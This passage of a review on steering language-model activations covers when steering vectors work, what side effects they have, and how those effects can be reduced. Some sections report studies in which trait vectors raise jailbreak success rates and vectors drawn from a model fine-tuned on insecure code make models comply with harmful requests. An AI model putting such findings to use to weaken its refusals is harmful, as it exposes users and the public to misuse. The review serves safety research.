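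### Are behaviours directions?

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in their activations. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Probes and successful steering provide considerable support for the weak version, but Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for language models.

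For a fixed vector to work well, the direction must also stay the same across contexts, and moving further along it must steadily strengthen the behaviour. Ideally, the direction would be perpendicular to those for other features, so that changing one feature doesn't affect the others. A feature could meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Csordás and colleagues (2024), whom Braun cites, found an exception in small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In these networks, different distances along the same direction represented different things rather than different amounts of one thing. Adding a vector to such an activation could therefore turn one item into another instead of strengthening it. The experiments show that networks can work this way, but they aren't evidence that large language models usually do.

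Braun also cites work on features that lie along curves or need several dimensions. An invented example shows why these defeat a fixed vector. Suppose a model places the seasons around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Moving to the next season requires these shifts:

| Change | Shift required |
|---|---|
| Spring to summer | (−1, 1) |
| Summer to autumn | (−1, −1) |
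| Autumn to winter | (1, −1) |
| Winter to spring | (1, 1) |

The average shift from one season to the next is (0, 0), so the steering vector for "next season" does nothing. The model still represents the seasons in an orderly way, and a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), moves every season correctly. This turn can be done with a simple matrix multiplication, but not by adding a fixed vector.

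Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is often too simple an operation for the target behaviour. That is plausible, but failures of averaged vectors are weak evidence for it, because fixed vectors trained at one layer scored far higher than averaged ones in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests. For those traits, at least, much of the problem was how the vector was made. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may also be hard to steer because the dataset is poor, or because what people call one behaviour is several in the model.

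A steering vector that works on inputs like its training data may fail on different ones, because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range. To test this, Tan and colleagues changed the prompts, for example by using a user message that told the model to show the opposite behaviour. Behaviours that were steerable with the original prompts mostly remained steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but steering was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. These results are consistent with directions that work across a fair range of contexts, though not perfectly.

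### Moving the concept or the answer

A vector can also have a consistent effect that isn't the intended one. When the answer letters were reassigned in the experiment by Gao and colleagues described earlier, vectors for judging social situations mostly favoured the original letter rather than the answer it had originally stood for. Under the five new assignments, between 94% and 98% of the test pairs moved towards the original target letter.

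To find out what the vectors represented, Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. If the target had been "C" during training, steering now favoured "Z" or "3", wherever that option appeared. The vector therefore seems to have represented something like "the third label", rather than a specific token or a position on the page.

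The result doesn't apply to every task or method, though a version of Inference-Time Intervention also followed the label more than the meaning in the three models tested. Averaged over four models, the CAA vectors did the same on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but Qwen's vectors followed the meaning. On the dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning overall, but Gao and colleagues steered middle layers there instead of ones about three quarters of the way through the model. They had found on the social situations that the label effect emerges mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may partly explain the difference between the two datasets.

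Researchers can easily check multiple-choice results by keeping the vector fixed, changing the labels and seeing whether the effect still follows the meaning. This check doesn't replace a test on free text. When Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to open questions, they found that multiple-choice scores and written replies could support different conclusions.

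### Different vectors with nearly the same effect

Even a vector that passes this check may not be the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that tests of behaviour can't single out one vector. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change ≈ αJv

where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output score changes with each activation. If J gives zero for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two activations, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would do exactly the same thing.

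The algebra is correct, but a real model may not have any directions with zero effect on the output of its later layers. Llama 3 has far more possible next tokens than the 4,096 activations, so every direction can change J's output at least a little. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one input may have some on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath used the activations on 200 prompts to estimate how many directions are unused, and found noticeable variation in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Later layers may still respond to changes in directions where activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check this. Also, if they recorded one activation per prompt, the 200 activations could vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the space would have looked unused in any model with this many dimensions.

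The main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and used automatic classifiers to score the replies. It then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector. Scores with the original and altered vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold the study set for a negligible effect. This is a mild test, because every altered vector still contains the whole original one, and there is little reason to expect a random addition to change formality.

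A second test compared the averaged vector with one from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Since the vectors point in largely opposite directions, such close scores would be surprising unless neither vector changed sentiment much.

The evidence that these vectors have the same effect on the output as a whole is much weaker. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. They instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. In Qwen, it changed the output 67% to 73% as much.

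Simple geometry gives almost exactly that ratio even if the model ignores no directions. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L. Swapping the steering vector for a random one of the same length moves it by about √2 × L, because a random direction in a space this large is almost perpendicular to the steering vector. If every direction affected the output equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios in Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which suggests that its steering vectors affected the output more than random directions did.

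Many different vectors can give similar scores on one trait while changing other parts of the output. If adding a vector makes a model's replies more honest, that alone doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably shifts behaviour and that the limit concerns what a vector represents. Someone who only wants politer replies can still use any vector that produces them, and can choose among the candidates by what else they change.

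### Pushing against a strong preference

Steering can also fail because the model already gives its original answer a very high probability. For the six most steerable behaviours, Braun's vectors raised the margin by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the training prompts. If a vector shifts the log-odds by 3 towards a wrong answer, a right answer that starts with a probability of 60% falls to about 7%. One that starts at 99.9%, as Canberra might when the question is the capital of Australia, falls only to about 98%.

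By Tan and Braun's measure, the vector works equally well in both cases, but only the first answer changes. Bringing the second to even odds would take about 2.3 times the strength, if the effect kept growing in proportion, and higher strengths risk damaging the text. A vector that makes a model give in on questions where it weakly favours the correct answer may therefore have no visible effect where it strongly favours it.

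Tan and colleagues found some evidence that vectors transfer better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaves similarly under both. The correlations between transfer and the difference in behaviour were weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The researchers point out that people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show, which is where vectors may transfer worst.

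The rest of the model can also undo part of an edit, which is probably why removing the misalignment direction at only one layer worked less well than removing it at every layer. In free text, each new token depends on the text generated so far, so a response might start out steered and then return to the model's usual answer while the vector is still active. The multiple-choice tests couldn't detect this, because they measure only the first token of the answer.

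## What side effects do these edits have?

An edit that produces the intended behaviour often changes other behaviours too. For example, zeroing 1,000 weights made Llama less sycophantic but also less willing to accept good corrections. Testing only the target behaviour would not reveal this.

### Why an edit reaches beyond its target

Weight edits have side effects partly because several behaviours use the same weights. The pruning method protects only the abilities that its preservation examples cover, and none of those examples contained a correction from a reliable source.

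Steering one behaviour can also affect another if their directions overlap. Suppose v is the steering direction and u is the direction for another behaviour, scaled to length 1. Adding αv to an activation moves it along u by α(v · u), which is zero only if v and u are perpendicular. If v also has length 1 and its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, a strength α of −5 moves the activation 5 units against v and 3 units against u. Changing α scales both shifts by the same factor, so it can't remove the shift along u while keeping the one along v.

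The training data can also cause side effects, whatever the method. Suppose every example shows a mistaken user and a model that keeps its answer. The model may learn to ignore unsupported claims, or it may learn never to change its answer, because both rules fit the examples equally well.

### Fewer bad changes of mind, and fewer good ones

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured warranted and unwarranted changes of answer separately. They asked the model a question. If it answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The yielding rate is the share of these correct answers that the model abandoned. If it answered wrongly, the next message gave a reference note supporting the correct answer. The updating rate is the share of these wrong answers that the model corrected.

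They compared DPO, SFT and activation steering on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For DPO and SFT, they trained a LoRA on examples of pushback, examples of good corrections, or both. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair gives the change in yielding, which should fall, then the change in updating, which should rise.

| Training | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA | Average |
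|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pushback only | −26.6 / +0.1 | −41.9 / +9.6 | −32.9 / −53.7 | −25.9 / −18.3 | −31.8 / −15.6 |
| DPO, both kinds | −20.8 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 | −20.8 / +8.4 |
| SFT, pushback only | −34.4 / −1.7 | −29.7 / +1.3 | −10.5 / −9.5 | +5.5 / +1.1 | −17.3 / −2.2 |
| SFT, both kinds | −33.4 / +9.0 | −22.9 / +5.7 | −5.1 / −2.8 | +6.7 / +3.6 | −13.7 / +3.9 |

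The worst loss was on EX-FEVER, which asks whether claims are true or false. Before training, Llama corrected about 80% of its wrong answers there, so a drop of 53.7 points removes most of that ability. On PopQA, which asks open questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both rates. The question format may partly explain the difference. On a true-or-false question, giving in and accepting a correction both mean switching to the only other answer, so a model that learns not to switch will do neither.

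DPO on pushback also reduced updating more when the evidence came from the user. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, updating fell by 18.3 points when the explanation came as a reference note and by 53.2 points when the user presented it as their own view. The training seems to have taught the model to discount what users tell it, even when they are right.

Adding examples of good corrections to the pushback examples let DPO keep about two thirds of its average reduction in yielding, and updating rose instead of falling. However, yielding on AQuA went up. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded to begin with, and DPO on pushback made it yield more on all four datasets.

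Across the four models, 12 of the 16 DPO runs on pushback reduced yielding, and nine of those 12 also reduced updating. For SFT, the figures were 13 and nine. These counts somewhat overstate how regular the problem is, because Ma and colleagues counted any drop, however small, even if it appeared with only one of the two sources of evidence.

Steering was tested only on TruthfulQA. Steering Llama-3.1 with the yielding vector alone lowered yielding by 2 to 6 points and didn't reduce updating. DPO lowered yielding by 27 points and SFT by 34. Weaker interventions usually have weaker side effects, which may be why steering looks better than training here.

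### Do the two kinds of change share a mechanism?

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated which parts of each model contributed most to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, the top 50 MLP neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating had 32 to 45 neurons in common, depending on the model. Almost none would overlap by chance. The steering directions for yielding and updating were also roughly similar, with average cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

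This fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy and warranted updating share some weights, but the measurements probably overstate the overlap. The baseline for both behaviours was the question with no second message, so both directions include the effects of any second message on the activations, such as marking that the conversation has moved on. A neutral second message would have been a better baseline. Both attribution scores also measure effects on the choice between the right and wrong answers, so neurons that help produce any answer could score highly on both.

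### Resistance to misuse can move either way

A vector for one trait can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors for a range of traits that weren't explicitly about refusal and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points.

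A trait's meaning poorly predicted whether its vector raised or lowered the success rate. The vector's cosine similarity with a refusal direction was a much better predictor. The team computed this direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In five of the six models, the correlation between this similarity and the vector's effect on the success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed against refusal made these models easier to misuse, while vectors that pointed along it made them harder to misuse. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

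A vector that pointed along the refusal direction also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A trait vector that seems to make a model safer may therefore just make it refuse more requests of all kinds.

When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors before adding them, the changes in jailbreak success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. So overlap with this direction causes some of the effect, but most of it must have other causes. They suggest that refusal involves several directions and that later layers may restore the removed component. If vectors that overlap with one refusal direction tend to overlap with the others too, cosine similarity with that one direction could predict the effect well even though the direction causes only part of it.

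### Vectors taken from a misaligned model

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector, which changes no weights, can cause emergent misalignment, the spread of misconduct from one narrow subject to others.

They first trained a LoRA on programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences between their activations, whereas CAA compares one model's activations on contrasting prompts. The vectors from this two-model method contain whatever the fine-tuning changed, and making one requires a misaligned model first.

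Cao's team added the vectors to the original model at selected layers while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens. They tested it with harmful requests in 16 categories from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. A reply counted as misaligned only if a judge model rated it harmful and scored its coherence above 50 out of 100. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies on StrongREJECT.

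| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The steered models also had the highest rates on HEx-PHI. Control vectors made the same way from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't produce comparable increases, which is good evidence that the rise depends on the content of the fine-tuning and isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also raised the rates in Qwen3.5-27B.

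Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than the fine-tuning it is derived from. The comparison is uneven, though, because they used a steering strength of 3, which adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused at each chosen layer. In Qwen3.5-27B they steered at four neighbouring layers, so the additions built up. At a strength of 1, only 0.3% of that model's replies were misaligned. The rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where almost none of the replies were coherent. The exact rates are uncertain, since the rate at a strength of 3 is 12.8% in this series but 23.3% in the main results, for what appears to be the same setting.

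Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model complies. Emergent misalignment also includes bad behaviour in response to innocent questions, which these tests don't cover. The vectors may work partly by weakening refusal, as some of the trait vectors did.

### Measuring many behaviours after one edit

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), checks for side effects more systematically. It uses 18 datasets to measure nine areas of behaviour, including refusal, hallucination, bias, reasoning and social behaviour such as sycophancy. Siu's team applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the aim of suppressing refusal, reducing hallucination or reducing bias. They summarised the side effects of each intervention as

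entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all datasets outside the target area).

If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the entanglement is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. Improvements count as much as losses, so entanglement measures how much the other scores changed rather than how much they got worse.

General reasoning changed little, with average entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest single drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic. Reducing hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

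Many steering studies test for damage only with general-ability benchmarks such as MMLU. In these experiments, reasoning tests would have missed most of the side effects.

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so moving along one direction disturbs unrelated features. Their experiments don't test this. It would explain why the side effects differ so much between models, because each model could pack its features differently.

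### Steering only when it is needed

The simplest remedy is to reject settings that disturb ordinary text. By default, Siu's team discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, steering often affected refusal and hallucination more, but entanglement often more than doubled.

Conditional steering instead decides for each prompt whether to steer. It compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector for prompts that need steering, and adds or removes the steering direction only if the two are similar enough. For suppressing refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement.

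Conditional steering worked worse for bias, because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions for the threshold to separate them. A condition also can't prevent side effects on prompts that meet it. Conditionally steering Llama against one kind of hallucination still made it more biased and worse at moral questions, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

Preventative steering avoids the problem differently, since it removes the vector before anyone uses the model.

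### Removing the unwanted part of a vector

One can also apply the projection described earlier to the steering vector v, to remove its overlap with a direction u that should stay fixed. If u has length 1, the result is v − (v · u)u. When the cosine similarity between v and u is 0.6, the steering vector keeps 80% of its length.

When Ma's team removed the overlap between the yielding and updating directions, the number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. They counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved with both sources of evidence. The gains were small. In Llama-3.1's best setting, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points, or about five, three and one questions on a test of about 120.

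Subtracting a known direction also did little to preserve refusal, so *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) used training to find the direction to subtract. The loss rewards the steered model for refusing harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. Two constraints limit how much the edit can weaken the intended trait or add refusals of harmless requests. Across three traits in three models, this brought average jailbreak resistance close to or above the unsteered level. It kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model, and false refusals rose little.

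The constraints prevented many false refusals. In a test on one trait in Llama, false refusals were 13 points above the unsteered level without the limit on them, and 50 points above it without either constraint. The version with neither constraint would have looked best if judged by safety score alone.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the trait. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because subtracting a vector's overlap with the trained direction can also add something new to the vector. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the trained direction is (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction gives (0.64, −0.48), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. Training may therefore have found a new vector that keeps the trait and promotes refusal, which would also explain why many of the steered models resisted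 misuse better than the unsteered ones.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that steering finds directions with a strong local influence on refusal in one particular model. These directions may not be specific to safety or stay the same after more fine-tuning, so a successful edit doesn't show that safety occupies a fixed region of the activations. It would be wise to retest a repaired vector whenever the model changes.

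### Does full fine-tuning have the same side effects?

Full fine-tuning can also have some of these side effects. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found emergent misalignment after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the chat-training experiment described earlier, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen's general-knowledge score more than training selected attention heads did. The studies of updating and of misaligned vectors compared steering with LoRA training, so neither is direct evidence about full fine-tuning.

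A fair comparison should also compare methods' side effects at the same level of success on the target. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by testing adjustable methods over a range of strengths. They compare 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and SFT, on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of target success, writing quality, general ability, safety, and dependence on language and training data. The task is to work a given concept into replies, as in AxBench. To save computation, they tested SFT on only 20 of the 500 concepts, so its results rest on much less data than the others.

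Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects overall. On the 9-billion-weight model, Heyman and Vandeputte's varying shifts at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the other measures worsened by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. Trained interventions generally gave a better trade-off than vectors calculated without training. For most methods, increasing the strength increased both the target effect and the side effects.

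When Yang and colleagues gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the replies were less fluent and less relevant to the request than with English prompts. They still see a use for steering when someone needs a very strong effect and can accept the side effects, because the strength is easy to raise.
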